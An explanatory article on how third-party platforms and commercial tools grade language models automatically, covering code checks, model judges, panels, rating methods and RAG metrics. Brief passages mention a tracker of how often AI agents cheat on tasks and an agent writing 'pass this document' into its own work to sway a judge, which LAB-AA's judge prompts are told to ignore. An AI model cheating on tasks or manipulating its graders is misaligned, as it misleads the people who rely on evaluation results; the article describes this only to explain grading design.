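# Automated evaluation of language models by third-party platforms and its limits

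## What is a third-party evaluation platform, and what is an automated grader?

A language model is a program that produces text, code or actions in response to written instructions. Evaluating a language model means giving it a task and grading what it produces. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models, and outside organisations then test many of the same models. A third-party platform is a commercial or non-profit service that evaluates language models, or applications built on them, and is run by someone other than the model's developer. Businesses and governments use the results to decide which models to adopt and for what.

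An automated grader is any program that scores an output without a human reading it. It may be a few lines of fixed code or another language model, which is then called a model judge or, usually in research papers, "LLM-as-a-judge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses nearly the same definition in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It counts an evaluation as automated when scoring happens "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". People may still write the questions and decide what a good answer contains.

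### Kinds of platform

Independent benchmarking services run the same tests on many models and publish the scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into one number, the Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the index. Epoch AI, a research group funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations, runs some benchmarks itself and collects results for others from official leaderboards.

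It is useful to rerun a developer's tests because small changes in prompts and settings can change a score. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, a gap it attributes to differences in settings. Such gaps do not usually mean that developers inflate their results. Most of the developer-reported GPQA scores that Epoch AI checked closely matched its own. Reruns are more often useful because they test every model under the same conditions.

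Many of those conditions come from the harness, which is the software that gives a tested model its prompt, tools and limits and collects its output. The harness matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Artificial Analysis runs its office-work test, AA-Briefcase, in a harness called Stirrup, which gives the model a tool for running code, no internet access and at most 500 turns per task. Anthropic's engineers point out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A weak score can therefore come from either the model or the harness.

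Arena works differently, because people do the grading. *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper that introduced the site, describes how a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for the better one and only then learns which models they were. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are shown do not count towards the rankings. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, to the remaining votes. The resulting ratings resemble Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Arena's main rankings are not based on an automated grader, but several automated tests have borrowed its format. Arena also sells evaluations to model developers and other companies.

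A company that has built a customer-service chatbot needs to know whether it works on its own customers' questions, which no public ranking can measure. Langfuse and Braintrust sell evaluation tools to such companies. In a worked example from Langfuse's *Core Concepts*, a team tests a new prompt on stored questions, releases it once the results look good and continues to score live conversations. The team then notices that the bot answered a French question in English, and adds that question to the stored set so that future tests catch the same failure. On Braintrust, a company can score outputs with ready-made graders, with a model that follows plain-language instructions, or with custom code. Each method gives an output a score between 0 and 1.

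Specialist safety testers look at how models behave more than at how capable they are. Their work includes red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and measuring propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it has the chance. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that shows, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks.

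The grading methods do not depend on who runs the test. The US standards agency NIST wrote its January 2026 draft guidance for developers, companies that deploy models, and third-party evaluators. It introduced the guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Kinds of automated grader

An invented task can show how the graders differ. A company's software support contract ends on 31 December 2026 and renews for another year unless the company gives written notice at least 60 days before that date. The office manager asks an AI agent to find the last day to give notice and enter it in the shared calendar. Counting back 60 days from 31 December gives 1 November.

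Suppose that three models do the task, with these results:

| Answer | Date in the message | Shared calendar | Rest of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 November | Entry on 1 November | Nothing |
| Late | 2 November (the model counted back from 1 January) | Entry on 2 November | Clear and polite; mentions written notice and the renewal clause |
| Invented fee | 1 November | No entry, though the message reports one | Mentions written notice and the renewal clause; adds a cancellation fee that is not in the contract |

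#### Unit tests and final-state checks

Grading with fixed code requires the least judgment. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of software and compares the result with the expected one. After an agent finishes a task, a final-state check uses code to inspect the files, databases or accounts the agent was supposed to change. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 computing tasks, counts a task as passed only if all its tests pass. AutomationBench-AA uses code to check agents' work in simulated office software and adds guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks one scores zero for the task, regardless of what else it completed.

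For the contract task, the code would look for a calendar entry on 1 November. The short answer passes and the other two fail. The check is useful for catching the invented-fee answer, whose message reads as if the job were done. Anthropic similarly warns that a flight-booking agent's closing message may report a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A guardrail could also confirm that no cancellation email had gone to the supplier.

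The check covers only the calendar, so the short answer would still have passed if it had put the right entry in the calendar but the wrong date in its message. Checks of this kind can also fail good work if the instructions are vague. If the manager had written only "the calendar", an agent that chose her personal one would fail even though it had followed her instructions. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found this problem in a task that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests depended on a particular location.

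#### Matching to a reference answer

A reference answer is an answer that the test's makers decided in advance is correct. For the contract task it would be "1 November 2026", and the grader compares each model's date with it. Simple code can do this, but it can be unfair. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so random guessing should earn about 25%. Yet the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs, because the grader gave no points for answers that weren't in the required format. A strict match on the contract task would likewise reject "Nov. 1st".

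A model judge can make the comparison more flexibly. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions across many subjects. The judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, not work out the answer itself. On the contract task, it would pass the short answer and fail the late one. It would also pass the answer with the invented fee, because the date is right and the comparison doesn't cover the fee or the missing calendar entry.

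The grade then depends on whether the reference answer is correct. Suppose the contract has another clause, under which notice that arrives at a weekend takes effect on the next working day. Since 1 November 2026 is a Sunday, the last safe day is Friday 30 October, and a model that read the contract more carefully than the test's makers would lose the point. In a similar case, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in the benchmark τ2-bench under the test's fixed criteria because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

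#### Rubric grading by a model judge

Many tasks have no single right answer. For these, graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria for one task, each usually marked pass or fail. (The International Network instead defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels, each with its own explicit criteria.) A rubric for the contract task might require the message to give the date 1 November 2026, state that notice must be in writing and refer to the renewal clause. The model judge decides whether the answer meets these criteria.

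The short answer now meets one of the three criteria, the late answer meets two, and the invented-fee answer meets all three. The late answer is the only one with a wrong date, but it beats the short answer if the score is the average share of criteria met. If an answer must meet every criterion to earn any credit, the short and late answers both score zero. Artificial Analysis reports both kinds of score for GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, and uses the stricter one as its headline score.

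The information given to the judge matters as much as the criteria. In GDP.pdf, the judge gets the question, the model's answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document. Without the contract, such a judge cannot spot the invented fee. Platforms can fix this by supplying the source. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal-work benchmark from the company Harvey, described in *AI Model Evaluations*, grading includes checking every document against the task's source files, and a material invention cancels the credit for otherwise perfect work.

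The calendar is harder to check because it does not come with the answer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary model judge works only from the text it receives and what it learned in training, so it cannot open a database or rerun a program before it decides. The survey covers newer judges that can do these things with their own tools. Their approach is closer to the final-state check, but with more judgment about what to look for.

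#### Pairwise comparison by a model judge

In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two outputs for the same task and chooses the better one or, in some tests, declares a tie. Arena uses the same format with human voters. Pairwise comparison suits work where quality is a matter of degree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, consider it especially effective when the differences between outputs are subtle and hard to quantify. Artificial Analysis uses it in GDPval-AA, where models produce files for tasks from 44 occupations and a grader ranks two submissions without knowing which models made them. Artificial Analysis then converts the rankings into Elo ratings.

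This method also requires the most from the judge, which has to decide what "better" means as well as which output is better. A judge that does not recount the days could easily prefer the late answer to the short one, because the late answer is clearer and more helpful except for the date. A comparison also only ranks the two outputs relative to each other, so if both models had given 2 November, one of them could still have won.

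A judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one output 5 and another 4, but choose the second when comparing them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A rating system combines the verdicts into a single ranking, so readers of the ranking will not see these contradictions.

#### Panels and mixtures

Some platforms use a judge panel, a set of several model judges, to depend less on any one judge. Platforms use these panels in different ways. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis draws one judge from a panel of three to decide each check, so different judges may grade different checks on the same submission. In its medical-records test, MLCR-AA, and in the legal-work test, all three judges rule on the same question. MLCR-AA takes their majority vote, while the legal-work test scores each task by the share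 of judges that passed the answer on every criterion.

An evaluation may also combine different kinds of grader. FrontierCode 2.0, which asks for changes to real open-source software, runs tests on the code and uses a model judge with a rubric. A change that fails any blocking check scores zero. For the contract task, a calendar check and a rubric that included the source would together have caught the late date and the invented fee.

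### Why model judges spread after 2023

Researchers had automatic graders for written text long before they had model judges. The best known are BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries. Both count the words, or short runs of words, that an output shares with a reference text. This takes little computation, is repeatable, and works tolerably when good answers tend to look alike, but it works badly on open-ended answers. If the reference is "The last day is 1 November 2026", the wrong answer "The last day is 2 November 2026" shares six of its seven words with it, while the correct answer "Cancel no later than the first of November" shares only two of its eight. Li and colleagues add that such measures often fail to capture fluency, logical coherence or creativity.

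People can judge all of that, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. The volume of grading has also grown. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria across its 100 tasks, and each model attempts every task five times, so grading one model takes 6,375 verdicts. A service that tests each new release within days could hardly hire professionals to make them all.

By 2023 language models could follow grading instructions in plain language and apply them to thousands of outputs. The MT-Bench study of that year had a model choose the better of two answers, a judgement people had been making. Other researchers gave model judges explicit rubrics. You et al. describe how developers then went beyond testing and began to use the judges' verdicts to filter training data and as reward signals in training. Model judges are attractive partly because some work is too long or too specialised for people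 to check reliably unaided, a problem that researchers study as scalable oversight.

The International Network warns that the decision to automate can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily score and away from what they wanted to measure. This shift does not show up in any single verdict. The Network advises evaluators to treat the decision to automate as a design step in its own right, and to compare the automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample of the outputs.

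## How does an independent benchmarking service grade answers?

Artificial Analysis publishes the judges, scoring rules and many of the prompts behind its tests, so a reader can follow an answer from the tested model to the published score. Five of its tests show how differently one service can grade: HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf, GDPval-AA, the legal-work test Harvey LAB-AA, and AA-AnalystAgent, which asks for figures from spreadsheets. The service replaces its judges as newer models appear. In late November 2026 it used these:

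| Test | Judge | What the judge reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | GPT-5.6 Luna | Question, reply, reference answer | Whether the answers match |
| GDP.pdf | GPT-5.6 Luna | Question, reply, one criterion | Whether the reply meets the criterion |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Gemini 3 Flash, plus fixed code | Question, answer, reference answer | Whether the answer is correct |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Instructions, finished documents, criteria | Whether the documents meet each criterion |
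| GDPval-AA v2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 | Task, reference files, two submissions | Which submission is better |

### One judge and a reference answer

In HLE-Diamond, the tested model must give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. The judge receives the question, the whole reply and the reference answer. It copies the final answer from the reply, or writes "None" if the reply doesn't commit to one. It then explains whether that answer matches the reference answer and finishes with "yes" or "no".

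Under the prompt, the judge must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer. The judge can therefore be less capable than the models it grades, but it must also follow the reference answer even when it could have recognized that the answer was wrong. The judge has some discretion over numbers, because the prompt allows a small margin of error without defining it. If the reference answer is 12.5, then 12.49 would almost certainly pass, but 12.3 might pass or fail.

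AA-Omniscience, a 3,000-question test of factual knowledge, uses the same judge but has four possible grades: correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted. It includes the last grade because it penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer.

GPT-5.6 Luna replaced three older judges on three tests in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) chose it because its grades agreed strongly with human judgment. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point after the change.

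### One criterion at a time

In a published example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, a model must identify which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of inherited connective tissue disorders, a medical document links to mutations in the gene TNXB, and explain what distinguishes them. An answer from Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria in the rubric. It missed the remaining one because it listed a related condition, CAH-X, as a separate subtype. The answer therefore failed on the headline measure, which requires meeting every criterion, and scored 90.9% on the secondary one.

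The judge gave a short reason for each verdict. It needed little medical knowledge, because the criteria contained the facts to look for. One criterion, for instance, required the answer to mention that a certain kind of scarring is absent in one subtype, so the judge only had to find that statement.

Nobody checked the claims that the criteria did not mention, such as the answer's claim that CAH-X is linked to abnormal heart valves. The judge could not have checked this claim anyway, because it is not given the source document.

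The judge doesn't see the name of the model it is grading, so it cannot favour a model by reputation, though the writing style may give some clues. Scores from Artificial Analysis are not directly comparable with those from Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf. Surge AI grades the same tasks with a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and sends models the original PDF, while Artificial Analysis sends text it has extracted from the PDF, plus page images for models that can read them.

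### Code that can overrule the judge

In AA-AnalystAgent, an agent receives a folder of spreadsheets and documents and has to calculate a value. It submits only the final value, which the judge compares with a reference answer written by a person. The judge follows detailed rules on formats and rounding. For example, a percentage and the equivalent decimal count as the same value, but the answer must have two decimal places if the question specifies two.

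Fixed code then compares the numbers in the answer with those in the reference answer. If they are equal, in the same units and at the requested precision, the answer passes even if the judge failed it. Otherwise, the judge's decision stands.

Suppose the question asks for an amount to the nearest cent and the correct answer is $64,792.45. If an agent submits 64792.45 and the judge wrongly fails it for the missing dollar sign, the code reverses the decision. If the agent submits 64792.54 and the judge misses the swapped digits, the code leaves the pass in place. The code corrects some mistaken failures but no mistaken passes, so it can only raise scores.

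Letting code pass answers but not fail them suits the test's scoring. Each agent attempts every question five times and gets credit only if all five answers are correct. One mistaken failure is therefore enough to lose the question, while a mistaken pass matters only if the other four attempts also pass. Code that could fail answers might also reject correct ones in an unexpected format, as happened to Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond.

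In another test, ITBench-AA, agents diagnose failures in computer systems and name the components responsible. The judge only matches these names to an official list, and code calculates the score. An agent that misses any of the true causes gets zero, and one that finds them all loses points for each wrong component it also named.

### Three judges and a check for inventions

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, announced its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the first version had more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria written by experts. Artificial Analysis runs a version called LAB-AA, which has 120 private tasks with 44 to 90 criteria each. Agents read case documents and produce files such as memos, deposition summaries and marked-up contracts.

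Each file must have exactly the name given in the instructions. If an agent produces none of the files a criterion refers to, the criterion fails without being judged. Otherwise, all three judges rule on it. The judges are prompted to ignore any text in the submitted work that addresses them or asks for a different verdict, because an agent could write "pass this document" into its own memo.

The first version of LAB-AA used a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the service had tested against a panel, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026). Version 1.1 introduced the three judges, which the service tested for self-preference. It also added a separate check for hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer.

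Because the rubric judges don't receive the case documents, a separate "lister" checks the agent's work against them and lists statements that look false, with quotations as evidence. A "skeptic" then re-examines each alleged error, upholds or dismisses it, and decides how serious it is. The whole task scores zero if the work contains even one material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The service reports minor errors but does not penalise them.

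The skeptic protects agents from false accusations, but it reviews only what the lister found, so any invention the lister missed goes unpenalised. The service names only one model for the check, GPT-6 Sol, so the two stages may also make some of the same mistakes.

The check for material hallucinations makes a large difference to the results. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8%. But Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, against 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting. The headline score was 8.9% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 15.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

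Although the test is of legal work, the check covers only the facts of the case. Artificial Analysis excludes citations to statutes and court decisions, so a memo that cites an invented court ruling would not lose its score under this check, though it might fail one of the rubric's criteria.

### Blind pairwise comparison

GDPval-AA uses 220 tasks from GDPval, a dataset OpenAI published. One example task in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to produce a one-page plan of a touring band's stage, with icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitors and a numbered list of connections. Two good plans could look quite different, so comparing answers in pairs suits the task.

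The judge receives the task, any reference files and the two submissions, which the service randomly labels A and B. Documents arrive as both text and images, so the judge can take layout into account. The service picks one of three judges for each comparison, except that work with audio or video always goes to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Artificial Analysis first compares a new model with a wide range of others. It then compares the model mostly with those that have similar ratings, because a close contest reveals more than one with an obvious winner.

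The service then fits ratings with a method called Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, *p* is the probability that model A would beat model B if the judge were perfect, and *q* is the quality of the judge. The judge then picks A with this probability:

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

If model A gives the better answer 80% of the time and the judge recognizes the better answer 90% of the time, the judge picks A 74% of the time. On the usual Elo scale, a 74% win rate implies a gap of about 180 points, but the true gap is about 240. Judges' mistakes make models look closer together than they are, and the service's method corrects for this. The service estimates the judges' quality from past comparisons, and says the order of the models stayed largely the same when it adopted the method.

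AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's office-work test, combines rubrics with pairwise comparison. The rubrics check whether the work is correct. Judges then compare pairs of submissions to decide which is more thorough, rigorous and well-supported, and which is more professionally presented. To combine the three results, the service turns the rubric scores into simulated matches and uses code instead of a judge to determine who wins. It then fits a rating to each part and merges the three ratings into one.

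For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis freezes this rating when it adds a model. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. The rubric judges for AA-Briefcase are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older set than the pairwise judges. They read the submitted work but not the sources it cites, and they are prompted not to fail a citation just because they can't open the source.

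### Three ways to use a panel

A service with three judges can use one judge for each verdict, average all three judges' scores or take a majority vote. One of the judges may be biased towards models from its own developer.

GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase pick one judge per verdict, which costs no more than using a single judge throughout. If one judge is biased, it makes only about a third of the decisions, so its bias has about a third of the effect, but no other judge reviews those decisions. In AA-Briefcase, the same judge handles a given rubric check for every model, so an unusually strict judge is equally strict with every model. This does not correct for a judge that favours some models over others.

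LAB-AA averages the scores of its three judges. If two judges pass a document on every criterion and the third fails it on one, the task scores two thirds, provided there is no material hallucination. This requires three times as many verdicts as using one judge. A biased judge still accounts for a third of the average, so the expected score is the same as if the service had picked one of the three at random. Averaging mainly makes the score less dependent on which judge grades which piece of work.

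The medical-records test, MLCR-AA, uses a majority vote of three judges, so the biased judge can now change a result only when the other two disagree. An answer passes only if at least two judges each find it both complete and accurate. Suppose the first judge finds an answer complete but inaccurate, the second finds it accurate but incomplete, and the third finds it both complete and accurate. The answer fails because only one judge approved it on both counts, even though two judges considered it complete and two considered it accurate.

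The choice between averaging and voting matters a lot when a rubric is long. Suppose a legal document meets all 55 of its criteria, the median number in LAB-AA, and each judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria at random. A single judge would then pass the document on every criterion only 58% of the time (0.99^55), and averaging the scores of three such judges would leave the expected score at 58%. If the judges voted on each criterion instead, a criterion would fail only if at least two of them made the same mistake, so the document would pass about 98% of the time.

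LAB-AA scores are averages, so occasional harsh verdicts could lower the scores of very good work. The service also publishes results that allow one or two missed criteria, which helps readers see how many failures were narrow.

That calculation assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. When all three make the same mistake, neither averaging nor voting helps. In the earlier contract task, a panel of three could miss the invented cancellation fee as easily as one judge if none of them had the contract. Choosing judges from different developers helps with faults particular to one developer's models, but not with faults that all the judges share or with missing information.

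Some tests use a single judge instead of a panel. In Code2Video-AA, which compares short videos that models create in code, the only judge is Gemini 4 Argon, which is also one of the models rated. *APEX*, a benchmark of professional work, switched from a panel to one judge. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) reports that the extended version uses only Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge and has each tested model attempt every task eight times instead of three. More attempts reduce the effect of luck on the tested model's work, but they don't correct a judge's repeated mistakes.

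### How much of the index depends on model judges

The Intelligence Index includes three of the tests described so far in this section that rely on a reference answer or rubric, along with AA-Briefcase. LAB-AA, AA-AnalystAgent and GDPval-AA stand outside it. Artificial Analysis gave its nine tests these weights in version 5.0.1, from November 2026:

| Method of grading | Tests and weights | Total |
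|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10%, CritPt v2 10%, AutomationBench-AA 5% | 40% |
| Model judge with a reference answer | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | 25% |
| Model judges with rubrics or pairwise comparison | AA-Briefcase 15%, GDP.pdf 5% | 20% |
| Fixed code and a model judge | FrontierCode 2.0 15% | 15% |

Model judges alone determine 45% of the index, or up to 60% if FrontierCode counts in full. More than half of that 45% comes from comparing answers with a reference, where the judge has the least room for interpretation. Only a fifth of the index comes purely from rubrics and pairwise comparison.

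Two months earlier, model judges alone determined a higher share, 65%, and fixed code determined 35%, according to the weights Artificial Analysis gave for version 4.3 in September 2026. Version 5.0 then dropped GDPval-AA, halved the weight of GDP.pdf and added Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses only fixed tests. By early December, the service had moved to version 5.0.2 and introduced Terminal-Bench 4.1, which keeps the tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 but updates the code that grades them.

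### The same legal tasks at another service

Vals AI, another benchmarking service, also runs Harvey's private set of 120 legal tasks. It uses two judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Vals AI, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). Each judge's score is the share of tasks in which every criterion passed, and the final score is the average of the two. Hallucinations carry no separate penalty. Vals AI describes this as Harvey's own grading method, but Artificial Analysis says Harvey uses a single judge.

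The harnesses differ too. Vals AI gives agents Harvey's tools and ready-made instructions for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Artificial Analysis provides neither, so its agents have to use general software.

The two services agree closely on how many criteria a model meets, but less closely on how many tasks it completes. Meta's Muse Wonder Full met 96.1% of criteria at Vals AI and 95.5% at Artificial Analysis, but its headline scores were 23.3% and 13.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3% and 15.0%, so it ranked below Muse Wonder Full at Vals AI and above it at Artificial Analysis. The hallucination check probably explains much of the difference between the services, since Muse Wonder Full averaged 0.62 material hallucinations per task and GPT-6.2 Astra only 0.06. The judges, harnesses and model settings also differ, so these figures can't isolate the check's effect.

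Vals AI also found faults unrelated to the judges' abilities. For example, the software that prepared Word files for grading did not preserve tracked changes, which lawyers use to mark up contracts. The judges could not see which text an agent had inserted or deleted, even when the criterion was about those edits. Vals AI fixed the problem and contributed the change to Harvey's code.

Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private set because no agent could have met them. Under partial credit, a criterion like that lowers a model's score by a point or two, but if a task counts only when every criterion passes, one impossible criterion prevents any model from completing it.

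## How do commercial tools grade applications in development and in use?

A company that tests its own chatbot or agent supplies the questions and usually decides what counts as a good answer. An evaluation vendor sells the company software that records what the application did, stores test questions, runs graders and charts the scores over time.

Customers can sometimes supply the judge model themselves. IBM's *Creating custom evaluations with LLM as a judge* describes a product that lets them connect an OpenAI model with their own access key. They then pay for more calls to that model when they grade more answers.

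### Before release and in live use

Offline evaluation runs the application on a fixed set of test questions, usually before each release. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes how the telecoms company Orange built such a set for a system that answers questions in French about the company's business. Employees read pages of company documents, wrote questions with correct answers, and marked the passages that contained the answers. Some questions had no answer in the documents, so the correct reply was "I don't know".

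Every version of the application gets the same questions, so the team can see whether a change improved the answers or broke something. The reference answers let a grader spot wrong or missing facts, and the team has time to use a slow judge or human graders. But the test covers only the questions somebody thought of and the documents as they stood at the time.

Online evaluation grades real conversations. It can catch new kinds of questions, outdated documents and deliberate misuse. Live questions have no reference answers, so the grader has to rely on what it can check from the conversation itself. It can check whether the company's documents support an answer, whether the answer reveals personal data, or whether a user is attempting a prompt injection (text meant to override the developer's instructions).

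IBM's product evaluates applications both in development and in use. For each metric, the customer chooses test data or logged live traffic, sets a schedule and picks a threshold. The results page lists the scores that violate a threshold.

Many companies grade only a sample of live traffic to save money. This works well for common faults: if 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 1,000 will usually show a rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Sampling is much less useful for finding rare faults. If an application gives 100,000 answers a day and 100 of them contain a serious error, a 1% sample will include, on average, one of those 100.

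Some companies also use online graders as guardrails, which check an answer before the user sees it and can block it. The user has to wait for this check, and the grader's mistakes now affect which answers users receive. A guardrail that wrongly fails 2% of good answers would block about 2,000 out of every 100,000.

### A custom rubric judge

IBM's documentation describes a judge that grades responses for completeness. The customer writes a prompt for grading a response as complete, partial or incomplete, and assigns these grades the values 1, 0.5 and 0. The software inserts each question and response into the prompt, converts the judge's grade into a number and combines the numbers into an overall score.

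If seven of ten answers are complete, two are partial and one is incomplete, the average is 0.8. Six complete answers and four partial ones also average 0.8, although none was graded incomplete. The customer can tell these cases apart by opening the individual records.

This judge receives only the question and the response, so it could rate an answer as complete even if its facts were wrong. The company could add the reference answer to the judge's prompt in offline evaluation, or the source document in live use.

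### G-Eval

A judge that grades from 1 to 5 tends to give the same whole number to many answers, which hides small differences between them. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed a way to get finer scores. It has four steps:

1. A person describes the task and one criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. A language model turns the criterion into evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking that the summary presents them in a logical order.
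3. The judge receives the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a score.
4. The software averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge would give it.

The last step is possible because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of score *s*, then:

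G-Eval score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

Suppose the judge gives one summary a 10% chance of a 2, a 60% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4. The summary's score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. If another summary has a 30% chance of a 2, a 60% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4, it scores 2.8. A judge that outputs only a single whole-number score would most likely give both a 3.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for a score 20 times and estimated the probabilities from how often it gave each score. The repeated requests make the method more expensive.

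The G-Eval paper tested its method on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with those ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One version of ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, reached 0.192. Most of the gain came from using a capable model with a clear criterion, since the correlation was still 0.502 without the probability weighting and 0.500 without the generated evaluation steps. The weighting helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

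### Faithfulness and related metrics

Many business chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches the company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the question. An answer is faithful if those passages support it.

The evaluation library Ragas measures faithfulness with a model judge. The judge splits the answer into short factual claims and checks each one against the retrieved text. The score is the share of claims that the text supports. For an answer about the software support contract from the earlier example, the result might look like this:

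| Claim in the answer | What the retrieved text contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The last day to give notice is 1 November 2026 | The end date, 31 December 2026, and the 60-day notice period | Supported |
| Notice must be in writing | A requirement for written notice | Supported |
| Without notice, the contract renews for a year | The renewal clause | Supported |
| Cancelling costs $200 | Nothing about a fee | Unsupported |

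Three of the four claims have support, so the score is 0.75. The score depends partly on how the judge splits the answer into claims. If it had treated written notice and renewal as one claim, the score would have been two out of three, or 0.67.

A faithful answer can still be wrong or incomplete. If the search had found an old contract with a 90-day notice period, an answer of 2 October would score 1.0. So would an answer that said only that notice must be in writing. A reply of "I don't know" contains no claims, so there is nothing to score.

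Other metrics cover some of these gaps. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, describe three that Ragas uses alongside faithfulness:

| Metric | How it works | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Context recall | The judge counts how many statements in the reference answer the retrieved text supports | Searches that missed necessary information |
| Context precision | The judge marks each passage as useful or not, and the score is higher when useful passages come first | Searches that rank irrelevant passages too high |
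| Answer relevance | The judge writes questions that the answer would fit, and software measures how similar they are to the original question | Answers that don't address the question |

For each useful passage, the tool calculates the share of passages up to and including that one that are useful. Context precision is the average of these shares. If only the first and third passages are useful, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83.

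The metrics are most informative together. Low context recall with high faithfulness suggests that the search missed relevant text but the model kept to what was retrieved. If recall is high and faithfulness is low, that suggests the model received the right text but added claims the text doesn't support. Context recall needs a reference answer, so it is mainly useful offline.

### How well these metrics match human labels

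Rehman and colleagues built their own version of the Ragas metrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and compared it with two human annotators on answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. For faithfulness, the tool's verdicts matched the annotators' on 90% to 93% of claims, depending on the document. The two annotators agreed with each other on 95% to 96%.

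These percentages are close, but nearly all the claims had support, so a judge that approved everything would also have agreed with the annotators most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring perfect agreement as 1 and the agreement expected by chance as 0. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 between the two annotators and from −0.01 to 0.30 between the tool and the annotators.

Rehman and colleagues still call the agreement very strong, because another measure that is less sensitive to lopsided labels gave values of about 0.9. Kappa is also imprecise when so few claims are unsupported. But companies use the tool's metric to find unsupported claims, and the tool and the annotators rarely agreed on which claims those were.

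A more recent judge did better on different data. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a test of Ragas faithfulness with GPT-5.1 on 50 answers. The scores correlated at about 0.8 with those of two experts, whose scores correlated at 0.96 with each other. The experts' average scores were 0.70 and 0.75, so this set contained more faults.

At Orange, Brabant tested whether the metrics could replace a human rating of the whole answer. Two evaluators rated the system's answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and detail, and Brabant compared these ratings with metrics from Ragas and three other libraries. Faithfulness and hallucination metrics correlated only weakly with the ratings, as one would expect, since they don't use the reference answer. METEOR, an older metric based on matching words, did surprisingly well.

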